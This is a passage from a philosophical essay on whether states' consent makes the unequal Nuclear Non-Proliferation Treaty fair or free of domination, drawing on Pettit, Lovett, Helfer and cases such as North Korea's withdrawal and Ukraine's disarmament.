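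A defender of premise 3 can reply that the master did not agree freely, because he had no acceptable alternative. Suppose instead that a farmer with a few cherry trees lives comfortably from her other crops and could leave the cherries to the birds without harm. The only local buyer offers her a tenth of what cherries fetch elsewhere, and she accepts because a little money is better than none. Her choice is free even by Serena Olsaretti's demanding standard. She can still reasonably object that the buyer is keeping nearly all the benefit of the trade only because she has nobody else to sell to. She did not want him to have that benefit, as she would if she were giving him a present.

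Wertheimer suggested judging whether a price is fair by comparing it with the price that informed people would agree on in a competitive market. Treaties have no market price, but one substitute is to ask what terms states would accept if none of them knew which side of the treaty it would be on. Hardly any state would accept the Treaty of Nanking on that basis. The NPT would be easier to accept. A state that did not know whether it would be one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states might let them keep their weapons for a time, if that was the only way to stop others from building more. It would have much less reason to accept inspections for everyone except the five.

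Wertheimer took seriously a puzzle about this kind of exploitation. The buyer was free to buy no cherries, which would have left the farmer with nothing, so it is unclear how offering her a little can be worse. One answer is that once he chooses to trade with her, he has a duty to share the benefit fairly, just as a man who need not have children must treat them fairly once he has them. But the puzzle does count against banning low offers, because the buyer might then stay away and leave the farmer worse off.

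The same is true of treaties, which is another reason to give a small state a claim to better terms rather than void its treaty. The state's consent also gives outsiders a reason not to block the treaty.

### Whether lower risk justifies nuclear inequality

A defender of the NPT can also argue from the treaty's results rather than from consent. Christopher Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, does so in remarks quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Is It's Not Fair a Childish Response to Being Denied Nuclear Weapons*. He calls an "unfair" outcome that prevents nuclear horrors "a perfectly good solution", and he thinks this holds even if complete disarmament is impossible.

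In Hudson Institute's *Haves and Have Nots*, Ford also finds it unusual that states so often debate nuclear weapons in moral terms, since they have not usually debated other technologies that way. One likely reason is that states without a new weapon have seldom had to promise never to get it. When they did accept permanent or long-term limits, complaints about fairness followed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain or the United States, and many Japanese resented it.

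The political scientist Joseph Nye gave a more careful defence in *Foreign Policy* in 1985. The American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987* (1987) introduces him as the architect of President Carter's non-proliferation policy. He argued that nuclear inequality can be justified if it lowers the risk for everyone. States could be equal because nobody had nuclear weapons or because anybody could build them. As long as the nuclear powers will not disarm, the realistic alternative to the NPT is that more states have the bomb, and the states without one might suffer most.

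Some evidence supports this defence. According to the Council of American Ambassadors' *Nuclear Weapons and World Order*, reports in 1962 predicted 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states by the late 1970s. Today there are nine, and *The NPT confronts emerging multipolarity* partly credits the regime built around the treaty. Alliances, cost and a lack of interest also kept the number down, so nobody can say how many more states would have nuclear weapons without the treaty.

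Even if the NPT lowered the risk a great deal, that shows only that it is better than no treaty. The non-nuclear states can compare it with a fairer treaty that would have been just as safe. The argument from risk therefore has to justify each privilege separately:

- *Keeping weapons in 1968.* This was probably necessary, since the nuclear powers would not have joined a treaty that disarmed them at once.
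- *Keeping them permanently.* This needs the further claim that disarmament would be more dangerous than the present situation. Some supporters of nuclear deterrence believe that, but the non-nuclear states agreed to a treaty that promised negotiations towards disarmament.
- *Exemption from compulsory inspections.* Inspections could not stop the five from having weapons, but they could have covered civilian reactors everywhere. It is hard to see how the exemption makes anyone safer, although the nuclear powers might have refused to join without it.
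- *The veto over amendments.* An amendment binds only the states that ratify it, so the five did not need a veto to protect themselves from new duties.

The claim that a treaty lowers risk for everyone also has to be true of each state. A treaty could reduce the overall danger of nuclear war while leaving one country more exposed to a hostile neighbour. Ukraine can make a fairly strong case that this happened to it, and if it is right, a lower average risk does not answer its complaint.

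### Tannenwald on fairness in the regime

In *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013), the political scientist Tannenwald argues that states can accept unequal rules if there is a principled basis for the inequality. In the NPT, this basis is the promise of disarmament, which makes the inequality temporary. Disarmament may be a long way off, she writes, but the prospect of it "cannot be nonexistent". She thinks the non-nuclear states increasingly see the treaty as a way for the nuclear powers to manage the status quo in their own interests.

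She reports several grievances. Nuclear deterrence protects the nuclear powers and their allies, while other states must rely on law and morality. The IAEA checks that non-nuclear states build no weapons, but no institution checks that the nuclear powers disarm. The inspection rules are also unequal, whereas the treaties on chemical and biological weapons apply the same rules to every party.

The fourth grievance concerns nuclear energy. Plants that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so some governments want other states to give up enrichment and buy fuel instead. The United Arab Emirates agreed to this permanently in a deal with the United States. South Korea resisted, and its leaders found it unfair that Washington allowed Japan to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel but wanted South Korea to do neither. The non-nuclear states accepted a treaty that preserved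 their right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination". If the powerful states now interpret that right more narrowly, they cannot justify the narrower reading by citing the other states' consent to the original treaty.

India's case raises a different problem of fairness. India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested nuclear weapons. Yet President Bush agreed in 2005 to open civilian nuclear trade with India, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its export restrictions in 2008. Indian leaders thought this corrected an old injustice. But states inside the treaty had given up nuclear weapons partly to get access to such trade, and India now received much of the same benefit while keeping its bombs.

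Ford and other critics reply that governments decide whether to build nuclear weapons based on security, and that complaints of unfairness are often an excuse. Tannenwald answers that many states with no interest in the bomb make the same complaints. She also thinks the complaints have consequences, because non-nuclear states have refused stricter inspections and tighter withdrawal rules. She accepts that security and economic interests explain some of these refusals.

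Her evidence is mainly about legitimacy in the descriptive sense, since she defines it as a general belief that a rule is proper and deserves obedience. That belief need not depend on whether a treaty is fair. Her point about principled inequality is moral, however, and Nye's defence needs something like it. If lowering risk justifies the inequality, each privilege should last only as long as it lowers the risk.

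### Legitimacy without fair agreement

Lefkowitz thinks good results can give international law some legitimacy without fair agreement, because governments are biased when they judge their own cases. A rule that comes from a flawed process may still be less biased than each government's own judgement, so states may treat one another more justly by following it. Lefkowitz takes the structure of this argument from Joseph Raz, who also requires that acting rightly on the matter be more important than deciding for oneself. Lefkowitz also thinks that those subject to a rule need some reliable way to tell that it meets this standard.

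A ban on new nuclear arsenals fits the argument well. Most governments probably think they could be trusted with a bomb, and their neighbours often disagree. Avoiding nuclear war is also more important than letting each state choose its own weapons. So a non-nuclear state may have a duty to respect the ban even if the bargaining in the 1960s was unfair.

But the five nuclear-weapon states are biased too. Each is inclined to think that its own arsenal keeps the peace and that its rivals should disarm first. The NPT leaves them largely free to judge how fast to disarm, and Lefkowitz's argument gives us reason to distrust that kind of judgement. His argument therefore supports the ban on new arsenals much better than it supports the exemption.

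It also applies only to some treaties. Lefkowitz thinks states have a duty to accept common rules only when they cannot treat one another justly without them. His examples include the ban on aggressive war and rules on cross-border pollution. A state is free to decline to join a common market, even if the market would benefit everyone, so a free and fair agreement still matters there.

This limit matters because powerful states have often claimed that their privileges had good results. The Western powers defended their courts in China partly by arguing that Chinese justice was cruel and corrupt, and Craven accepts that the treaties encouraged legal reform in China, Japan and Siam. Those reforms may have been improvements, but they did not entitle foreign powers to impose the terms, because China had no obligation to trade with the West. The states that judged the treaties' results also benefited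 from them.

### What consent adds to good results

If good results justify the NPT's ban, they give both India and Sweden a reason to respect it. India never signed the treaty, so Sweden's signature cannot be what justifies the ban. But Sweden did promise to respect the ban, and other states have relied on that promise. They can hold Sweden to the ban in a way that they cannot hold India to it.

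Consent can also settle a choice between good treaties. Several versions of the NPT might have lowered the risk equally, and states needed to agree on one. But bargaining power affects which version states agree on, so their agreement does little to justify the treaty's details unless the negotiation was reasonably fair, as Thomas Christiano's account requires.

Consent matters most when a treaty asks a state for more than it owes. A country with a dangerous neighbour might be safer with nuclear weapons, and other countries' safety may not be enough to require it to go without them. If it freely agrees to a ban on acquiring them, it has accepted the extra risk, and other states can fairly rely on that. Senegal took on little risk, so the justification for binding it to the ban hardly depends on its consent. The justification depends more on consent for West Germany and South Korea, but they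 came under more pressure to agree.

Privileges that do not make anyone safer are the hardest to defend. Good results cannot justify them, so only consent could, and consent is enough when a state gives something away because it wants to. The non-nuclear states asked for inspections for everyone and did not get them, so the exemption they accepted for the five nuclear-weapon states was not one they wanted to give.

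## Whether consent ends domination

If the non-nuclear states had gladly exempted the five nuclear-weapon states from inspections, they could hardly call the exemption unfair, but the five would have just as much power over them as they do now. According to premise 4 of the argument from consent, this power is not domination, because the non-nuclear states accepted it freely. Philosophers have long tested that idea on the extreme case of a person who agrees to become a slave.

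### The contract of slavery

Grotius defended absolute kings by arguing that if one man can give up his liberty and take a master, a whole people can do the same and take a king. Rousseau replied in *Of the Social Contract* (1762) that nobody in his right mind gives himself away for nothing, and that a people who did so would be mad, and madness creates no right. Payment would not make the agreement valid, because nothing can compensate someone who gives up everything, which presumably includes the payment.

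Rousseau added that parents cannot give away their children's liberty. He wrote that an arbitrary government would be legitimate only if every generation could accept or reject it, and that it would then no longer be arbitrary. The power to remove a king gives a people some control over how he behaves, even if they never use it, but their ancestors' consent to his rule does not.

John Stuart Mill gave a different reason in *On Liberty* (1859) for not enforcing a contract to sell oneself into slavery, which he said would be "null and void" in most civilized countries (quoted in Pérez Salazar 2021, *Mill on Slavery, Property Rights and Paternalism*). Mill thought society should usually let people arrange their own lives because their choices are evidence of what suits them. But someone who sells himself gives up every later use of his liberty, so the fact that he is still a slave ten years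 later is no evidence that he is content. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom cannot require that anyone be "free not to be free". He thought his reasons applied well beyond slavery, but he distinguished giving up one's freedom from accepting particular limits on it, which ordinary life constantly requires. Most treaties limit a state's freedom in this second way.

Rousseau and Mill asked whether a contract to become a slave is valid, but hardly anyone thinks the NPT is void. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that consent to a power does not stop it from being arbitrary, and that the people subject to it need to be able to contest it effectively. His argument applies to valid agreements too. If a man with good prospects sold himself into slavery to make his children rich, and a court enforced the contract, he would have chosen freely, and perhaps even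 wisely, but his master could still beat him or sell him to someone worse at any time.

### A past act and a present power

Free consent therefore does not always end domination. The reason can be set out as an argument:

1. One party dominates another for as long as it can interfere in the other's choices at will, without the other's control.
2. Consent is an act that the weaker party performed in the past.
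3. That act does not by itself reduce what the stronger party can do afterwards.

It follows that consent alone cannot end domination.

A defender of premise 4 might use Pettit's definition of arbitrary power to challenge the first step. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (2016), he describes it as the ability to interfere in a choice "without your permission or control". A state that ratifies a treaty seems to give its permission, so the power it accepts may not be arbitrary.

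Pettit's *On the People's Terms* (2012) describes a man who wants to drink less, so he gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at a day's notice. That evening he asks for the key and the friend refuses. The friend has interfered with him, but only as he asked, and the man can have the key back the next day. If he had instead told his friend to keep the key forever and to lock up anything else the friend thought best, he would have put himself in his friend's power, even though he consented in both cases.

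Permission prevents domination when it covers a specific kind of interference and the person who gave it keeps control. Pettit takes a similar view of governments in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*. He considers three theories on which a state is legitimate only if its will does not dominate its citizens, and argues that only the theory based on control rules out such domination.

The argument allows that a treaty can end domination if it gives weaker states control over what stronger ones do. The weaker states would get that control by consenting to the treaty, but the control itself would protect them.

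### How one state dominates another

In *Should Republicans be Cosmopolitans?*, Lovett (2016) restates three conditions for domination: the weaker party depends on the relationship, the other party is more powerful, and its power is arbitrary. West Germany's relationship with the United States in the 1960s met all three. West Germany could not easily do without American protection, it was much weaker, and no rule obliged Washington to keep its troops there.

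Lovett and Pettit disagree about what makes power arbitrary. In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), Lovett holds that power is arbitrary if no effective rules or procedures, known to everyone concerned, constrain it. Pettit holds that power is arbitrary unless the people subject to it control it. On Lovett's view, a treaty written by two superpowers would reduce domination if it reliably restrained them both, even if smaller states had no say in it. Pettit would want to know whether anything stopped the superpowers from rewriting the treaty.

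On either view, a party can have good reasons to accept domination. Lovett gives the example of people who take jobs in sweatshops, or as undocumented workers in rich countries, to support their families. This puts them under their bosses' arbitrary power, but it may be their best option. He adds that relative poverty can have the same effect, because other people's success raises expectations and those who are behind accept more domination to keep up. A state that accepts a protector to survive, or to get a technology its neighbours already have, may be just as reasonable. But the protector has the same power over it whether or not it had good reasons to sign.

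Pettit's ideal for relations between states is a world of free peoples. A people is free if its members control their own state and no outside body dominates that state. The outside body might be a stronger country, a corporation or an international agency such as the World Trade Organization. It can dominate a state by sending an army, imposing sanctions or making it hard for the state to enter an important agreement. Pettit thinks this matters because of its effect on individuals. If another country can block a government's policies at will, the citizens no longer fully control their government. He thinks only states that represent their people have a claim to freedom from outside domination, but *The Domination of States* (2016) argues against this restriction.

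If every state were free to do whatever it liked, each one's freedom would depend on its neighbours' restraint. Pettit therefore limits the ideal to what he calls sovereign liberties, choices that every people could exercise at the same time. They exclude military interference in other countries and taking an unfair share of common resources such as fish. Building nuclear weapons does not fit well among these liberties, because each new arsenal exposes other peoples to a threat they cannot control. So the ban on acquiring the weapons does not make a non-nuclear state unfree just by removing an option. But the same reasoning counts against the five nuclear-weapon states, which hold a liberty that Pettit's standard would deny to everyone.

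He suggests a straight-talk test for everyday use. Free peoples may bargain hard, but they can deal with one another frankly, and none has to adopt "the mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant". The resignation of Venezuela's ambassador suggests that the 1995 NPT extension conference did poorly on this test.

International institutions can help the weaker side or add to its problems. *Legitimate International Institutions*, a chapter by Pettit, starts from the claim that international agencies can dominate the states they regulate, much as states can dominate individuals. Democratic control helps make a state legitimate to its citizens, and an agency needs some equivalent for the states it regulates. The IAEA has a partial equivalent. Its member states elect 22 of the 35 members of its Board, and the outgoing Board chooses the rest, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology. A small state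 can therefore help choose the Board that supervises the agency's inspectors, but its influence is limited.

Laborde and Ronzoni, in *What is a Free State?*, argue that globalisation creates new ways for states and other bodies to dominate states, and that this exposes their citizens to domination too. In a passage that Lovett quotes, they write that supranational institutions often "amplify, rather than bind, interstate power". Powerful countries design the institutions, and weak ones have little choice but to join and little influence once inside. Laborde and Ronzoni object to rules that add to the power of already strong states, and would object much less to rules that restrained those states, so their argument does not imply that weak states would be better off with no institutions.

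### Treaties that restrain the strong

The slavery contract is a poor model for most treaties because the master promises almost nothing. When a large state and a small one agree on a border, each gives up the option of moving it. The small state, which previously had to rely on its neighbour's goodwill, now has a rule to appeal to, and other countries that signed similar treaties have some reason to support it. The neighbour may still break the rule, but it will usually lose more by moving the border than it would have before the treaty.

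Pettit accepts much of this. He thinks peoples can be free only under an international order that defines and helps protect their liberties. He also distinguishes constraints that a state does not endorse from those it opts into "under an international covenant or treaty". If Sweden has to keep its promise not to build a bomb, it is following a rule it adopted, and nobody dominates it merely by holding it to that rule.

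This is a good defence of the promise itself, but not of every power that states use to enforce it. The United States tolerated Pakistan's nuclear programme for years but threatened South Korea over its own. The ban on nuclear weapons can still be justified, but these cases show that a powerful state can decide for its own reasons when to punish a nuclear programme and when to tolerate it. A small state that depends on a powerful one therefore has to follow that state's changing preferences as well as the rules.

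### Authority in exchange for order

The political scientist David Lake makes a different case for accepting a stronger state's power. In *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), he argues that some states have authority over others, contrary to the usual view that independent states have nobody above them. By authority he means a right to command that the subordinate states recognise. The dominant state provides order, for instance by defending its subordinates and keeping trade routes open. In return, they accept its right to give some orders and usually follow them.

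Lake measures a country's subordination partly by how many troops the dominant state stations there and whether the country has allies of its own. He finds that subordinate states tend to spend a smaller share of their income on defence and to trade more openly. They are also more likely to join the dominant state's wars. These findings fit the idea of an exchange, because a government that expected its protector to abandon or attack it would probably spend more on its own army.

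Lake's dominant state must also bind itself or otherwise show restraint, because subordinate states will not grant authority to a state that seems likely to abuse it. If the dominant state fails to provide order, they may stop recognising its authority. The weaker side therefore has some leverage, which a slave does not have.

A subordinate state's leverage depends on what it could do without its protector. One of Lake's examples is the Dominican Republic, where the United States landed more than 20,000 troops in 1965 for fear of a second Cuba. Many Dominicans opposed the landing, but they had no practical way to withdraw their country from American authority. A dominant state that restrains itself to protect its reputation may also stop doing so when it cares less about its reputation. Its subordinates are therefore in a similar position to the lodger with a kind landlady. Lake's theory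 plausibly explains why states consent to hierarchy and often gain from it, but they could consent to a protector whose power remains arbitrary.

### Giving up powers as an exercise of freedom

Another defence is that a state uses its freedom when it gives some of it away. The Permanent Court of International Justice took a similar view in 1923, in the case of the *Wimbledon*, a ship carrying munitions to Poland. Germany had stopped the ship from using the Kiel Canal, although the Treaty of Versailles required it to keep the canal open. The Court ruled against Germany, reasoning that a state does not abandon its sovereignty by promising to do or not do something, because the right to make such promises is part of sovereignty.

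That seems correct, and a state that could not make binding promises would be less free, just as a person would be if nobody could rely on her word. But Germany had signed the Treaty of Versailles under threat of renewed war, so the case also shows how little we can learn from the principle about a state's actual situation. A person who sold himself into slavery also exercised a freedom, but that does not show how free he was afterwards.

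The defence works much better when states pool their powers and decide together how to use them. A member of the European Union can lose a vote on a trade rule and still have to apply it, but it helped to choose the voting system, can argue its case, and may be in the majority next month. It has given up some control over its own trade in return for some control over the other members' trade. Delegating a power to an agency can work the same way if the delegating states can supervise the agency and replace its officials.

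Under the NPT, the non-nuclear states delegate inspections to the IAEA, where they have a share of control. They joined the treaty freely, but they have no comparable share in decisions about the arsenals of the five recognized nuclear states, which kept those decisions to themselves rather than pooling them.

### Privilege in legal form

In *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004), the international lawyer Gerry Simpson uses the term "legalised hegemony" for arrangements in which smaller states accept great-power privilege as law. A small group of powerful states treat one another roughly as equals, while the rest recognise their superior position and the special rights and duties that come with it. Simpson traces the practice from the Congress of Vienna in 1815 to the UN Charter.

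Simpson distinguishes three meanings of the equality of states: that courts apply the law to all states alike, that all states have an equal part in making the law, and that each state has an equal right to exist and choose its own form of government. Legalised hegemony mainly damages equality in making the law. Luxembourg and the United States can appear before the same court on equal terms, even though only the United States can veto a Security Council resolution.

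Smaller states have not always accepted the great powers' plans. At the Hague conference of 1907, the great powers wanted a new international court on which they would always have judges and the smaller states would take turns. Ruy Barbosa, the Brazilian delegate, led the resistance, and the conference never agreed on how to appoint the judges. By refusing, the smaller states lost a court that might have been useful to them, but they kept the unequal plan out of the law.

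Legal form can make hegemony milder. The Charter gives the five permanent members a power to block resolutions, but no right to govern other countries, and it forbids them to attack anyone. A great power without a Charter would recognise no such limits. But legal form also makes the five members' privilege harder to remove, because amending the Charter requires ratification by all of them. The rules specify exactly when a permanent member may use its veto, but do not require it to give a reason. Even Lovett, who thinks effective rules can end arbitrariness, could reasonably call this power arbitrary, since the rule specifies who may decide but puts almost no limit on the decision.

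The smaller states' recognition gives the great powers a legal right to a position they previously held only by strength. That may make the great powers' conduct more predictable, and it gives other states a text to quote against them. But the great powers remain just as able to get their way on matters the text doesn't constrain.

### A non-nuclear state with and without the NPT

Lovett's conditions let us compare a state's position inside the NPT with its position if the treaty had never existed. A moderately rich state with no formal allies might border a nuclear-weapon state on one side and, on the other, a rival that could build a bomb within a few years. With or without the NPT, the UN Charter forbids its neighbours to attack it.

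| Condition | Without the NPT | Inside the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | The state may need a protector against both neighbours, unless it builds a bomb itself | It has less need of a protector against the rival, but has given up a possible substitute for one against the nuclear neighbour |
| Imbalance of power | The rival may get a bomb first. The gap with the nuclear neighbour could narrow if the state gets one | The rival stays roughly level. The gap with the nuclear neighbour lasts until that neighbour disarms |
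| Arbitrary power | No general treaty stops the rival from building a bomb, or a nuclear power from giving it one | Inspections and a legal ban restrain the rival. The treaty barely restrains what the nuclear neighbour does with its own weapons |

The NPT eases all three conditions in the state's relations with its rival, which is a large benefit. If the rival got a bomb, it could pressure the state in every later dispute, and the state would probably have to seek protection on whatever terms a nuclear power offered.

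In relations with the nuclear neighbour, the treaty mostly preserves the existing imbalance of power. It forbids the state to acquire a nuclear arsenal and leaves the pace of disarmament largely to the neighbour, though it did not create the neighbour's arsenal. It also maintains any dependence that results from the imbalance, and the consequences of leaving the treaty may add to that dependence. These effects matter much less to a state that could never have closed the gap in power.

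The treaty does least to limit arbitrary power over the use of nuclear weapons, although states could have written rules on this without requiring anyone to disarm. In Latin America, the five nuclear-weapon states promised, under a protocol to the Treaty of Tlatelolco, not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against that treaty's members. All five had ratified the protocol by 1979. They attached their own interpretations, and nobody can be sure they would keep the promise in a war, but the non-nuclear states asked for a legal limit and got one. States outside nuclear-weapon-free zones have mostly had to rely on political declarations, which a nuclear power can change by itself.

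The treaty may also extend the Security Council's reach. If the IAEA's Board finds that a non-nuclear state has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the matter to the Council, which can impose sanctions. Any of the five can veto sanctions against itself or a friend. The Council would have this power without the NPT, but the treaty gives it more occasions to sanction states that promised not to build a bomb, and hardly any to sanction the five.

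Nuclear weapons may give their owners less power than this argument assumes. Using one would risk retaliation by another nuclear power and enormous condemnation. In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann find that nuclear-armed states have been no better than others at forcing concessions through threats. On Pettit's account, a power is a weaker form of domination if its holder would suffer for using it, so this evidence lowers the estimate of how far the five dominate other states. It doesn't lower it to zero, because nuclear weapons can also discourage outsiders from helping a victim. Fear of nuclear war, for example, has limited what Ukraine's supporters will do against Russia.

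Whether the treaty leaves a state less dominated overall therefore depends on which neighbour it has more reason to fear. A state whose main danger is a non-nuclear rival is probably much freer inside the treaty. A state whose main danger is a nuclear-weapon state may be protected from other threats but less able to resist the worst one. Neither result depends on how willingly the state joined, because the inspectors would restrain its rival just as well if the state had been forced to sign.

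### What a state can get by consenting

Consent still changes a good deal. IAEA inspectors would violate Sweden's sovereignty if they entered a Swedish plant without its permission, but because Sweden agreed to inspections, they do nothing wrong by entering. Sweden also cannot reasonably object if the inspectors find something embarrassing while staying within the terms it accepted. It can still object to any power that goes beyond those terms, and to other states' freedom to decide matters on which it depends.

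The moment of consent is also a weaker state's best chance to ask for control, because large states then need its signature and may offer a vote, a court or a time limit to get it. In the 1960s, the non-nuclear states insisted on a time limit for the NPT, which gave them some power over the five nuclear-weapon states.

In 1995 the non-nuclear states consented to give up that power. Even if all of them had done so willingly, the five nuclear states would have had less reason to listen to them afterwards. Consent increased the weaker states' control in 1968 but reduced it in 1995, so premise 4, that free agreement as such ends domination, cannot be right.

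The non-nuclear states could recover some control without waiting for disarmament. A legally binding promise not to threaten them with nuclear weapons, extended to all parties, not only members of regional zones, would limit what the five nuclear-weapon states may do with their arsenals. A duty to report on disarmament at every review and answer other states' questions in public would also limit them, but the five weakened that proposal in the 2026 drafts.

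## What the right to leave a treaty adds

When the parties made the NPT permanent in 1995, each kept its right to withdraw. Premise 5 of the argument from consent, that a state renews its agreement by staying in a treaty it is free to leave, depends on that right. If the premise is true, a defender of the NPT does not have to rely on a signature given under pressure, or by a dictator on behalf of people who could not vote. Argentina joined under pressure in 1995, but it has had three decades to leave.

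### The rules on leaving

Article X of the NPT (UNODA's text) lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give all the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state in it what the events were. Most of this wording comes from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere but underground. The NPT's drafters added the requirements to state the events and to notify the Council.

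The withdrawing state judges for itself whether the events are extraordinary, so other parties can criticise its reasons but can hardly overrule them. But the privileges of the five nuclear-weapon states have been in the treaty from the start, so a state that left because of them would have to cite a later event, such as the failure of disarmament talks.

Under the United Nations' Vienna Convention, a party can leave a treaty by following its withdrawal clause, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If the treaty has no such clause, a party may not leave without the others' agreement unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A party leaving under either of these exceptions must give at least twelve months' notice.

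Withdrawal ends a state's future duties under the treaty, but not its responsibility for earlier violations or its duties under other law. If Argentina left the NPT, it still could not legally build a bomb, because its 1991 agreement with Brazil and the Treaty of Tlatelolco would still bind it. A state also cannot withdraw from only part of a treaty unless the treaty allows it. A non-nuclear state therefore cannot keep the NPT's ban on new arsenals and withdraw only from the terms that favour the five nuclear-weapon states.

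In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the law professor Laurence Helfer compares withdrawal clauses to insurance. A government that is unsure how a treaty will turn out risks less by joining if it can leave later, so more states join, and they may accept stricter duties. Most withdrawal clauses let a state leave without giving a reason, but arms control treaties often require one. Few treaties forbid withdrawal outright, but the 1934 treaty between Cuba and the United States does. It lets the United States keep its naval base at Guantánamo Bay until both countries agree otherwise or the Americans abandon it. Cuba's government has wanted the base closed for more than sixty years.

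Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. From 1975 on, there was about one withdrawal every ten days. But states had withdrawn from only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties made after 1945, and in many cases a government was dropping an obsolete treaty or replacing it with a newer one. The figures show that leaving is a normal legal act, but not that leaving an important treaty is easy. Helfer's data also could not establish whether some states leave more often than others.

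### Four tests of a real choice

A tenant may have the right to give notice whenever she likes, but she is not free to move if every other room in town costs more than she earns. A state's right to leave a treaty is effective only if it passes four tests:

- Leaving is lawful.
- The state can afford to lose the benefits of membership.
- Other states do not attack it or penalise it for leaving.
- Leaving puts it roughly where it was before it joined.

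Losing a treaty's benefits by leaving is different from being penalized for leaving. A state that leaves a trade agreement loses the low tariffs along with its obligations, and nobody has wronged it. But if it cannot maintain an acceptable standard of living without those tariffs, Serena Olsaretti's account of voluntariness implies that it does not stay voluntarily.

Once a state has lawfully left a treaty, the other parties cannot use the treaty's own sanctions against it, but they may still cut off aid or trade. According to Helfer, such pressure is hard to organise because each state would rather leave it to others. He therefore expects powerful states to impose most of it, alone or through institutions they influence. Under the NPT, the Security Council receives the notice of withdrawal, and each of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto any sanctions there. The states with privileges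 under the treaty thus have a large say in how severely the others are penalised for leaving.

Other states are unlikely to treat every departure alike. American law has long allowed trade sanctions against countries that ignore international limits on whaling, including countries that have left the whaling treaty. The studies Helfer cites found that the United States had never imposed them, partly because it had more important business with Japan and Russia.

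Penalties for leaving a treaty can be justified. If a state leaves the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to build a bomb, its neighbours have good reason to try to stop it. But then the danger to the neighbours justifies keeping the state in the treaty, and the state's supposed agreement adds little to that justification.

### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that members of a declining organisation can either leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). The possibility that they will leave gives their complaints weight. But if leaving is very easy, the members who care most may leave first instead of complaining. Hirschman noticed that in Nigeria, the customers who might have fought for a better railway sent their goods by lorry instead. The railway could rely on public money, so it did not improve.

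A state that leaves the NPT also can no longer speak at the review conferences. If Ireland and Mexico left in protest at the lack of disarmament, the five nuclear-weapon states would have two fewer persistent critics.

Strong states can sometimes withdraw, get the changes they want, and then return. The United States left the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and UNESCO in the 1980s, withdrew its funding, and rejoined both after they had changed. Helfer thinks this strategy works best for powerful states because others feel their absence more. A threat by Senegal to leave the NPT would win few concessions, since nobody expects Senegal to build a bomb. Other members would most want to keep the non-nuclear states that could build one, but those states could also expect the heaviest penalties for leaving.

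A state can also become dependent because it would lose a lot by leaving. In an earlier book, *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), Hirschman argued that a country gains power over a trading partner that would find it hard to replace the trade. Frank Lovett similarly measures dependence, one of his conditions for domination, by how much someone would lose by leaving the relationship. A state that would lose too much by leaving a treaty may have to put up with worse treatment from the other members.

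But a treaty can also be hard to leave because it benefits its members. A country whose rival has given up nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a lot to lose if the treaty collapses, but that alone does not give any other state power over it. The dependence is dangerous when particular states can make leaving harder, or can change how they apply the treaty because they know the others will stay.

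### North Korea in 1993 and 2003

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. On 12 March 1993 it gave notice that it would withdraw, citing an American and South Korean military exercise and the IAEA's demand to inspect two undeclared sites. The Security Council asked it to reconsider. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its notice on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its reactor programme in return for fuel oil and two new power reactors.

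That agreement broke down in 2002. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving at once, arguing that only one day of the old notice period remained. Article X does not provide for pausing a notice. The parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid, and the review conferences have avoided deciding.

Mohamed ElBaradei, then the head of the IAEA, said of North Korea that withdrawing from the NPT "does not get them off the hook of the Security Council", but the Council imposed no major sanctions until 2006, when North Korea tested a bomb. No country attacked North Korea, partly because its artillery could have shelled Seoul. It left the treaty much closer to a nuclear arsenal than it had been when it joined in 1985.

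North Korea's exit was effective, even if its legality was doubtful. But North Korea was hard to attack and had little foreign trade to lose, and the United States accused it of having violated the treaty for years before it left. An honest member with an open economy could expect worse consequences for leaving. North Korea's decision to stay in 1993 was also weak evidence of renewed consent, since it soon received fuel and the promise of reactors for staying.

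### States that cannot take back what they gave up

Ukraine sent the last of its Soviet warheads to Russia in 1996. It could make a good case today for withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty under Article X, because a nuclear-weapon state that had promised to respect its borders has invaded it. But withdrawing would not bring the warheads back. Ukraine would have to start a weapons programme under Russian bombardment and might lose the support of the countries that arm it, so its legal right to leave has almost no practical value.

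A state can lose knowledge as well as weapons. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that designing a bomb takes skills that people learn by working together and cannot fully write down. If they are right, a country can lose much of its ability to design one when its designers retire. Sweden is rich and has nuclear power stations, so it could probably build a bomb in time, but it no longer has the people who gave it a head start in the 1960s.

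Sweden is now choosing between staying in the treaty and an alternative much worse than the one it had before it joined. A defender of premise 5 might reply that every long promise has this effect. A pianist who gives up concerts for forty years cannot expect to play as well when she starts again, and nobody has wronged her. This is a fair reply to the charge that the treaty cheated Sweden, but it does not support premise 5, because it does not make Sweden's present alternative any better.

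Other states could leave with more nuclear capability than they had when they joined. Helfer warns that a member can build nuclear plants for peaceful purposes with foreign help, then give notice of withdrawal and use them to make weapons. The right to leave under Article X is therefore most useful to a state that joined with little capability and plans to cheat, and least useful to one that disarmed in good faith.

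### Iran's withdrawal bills

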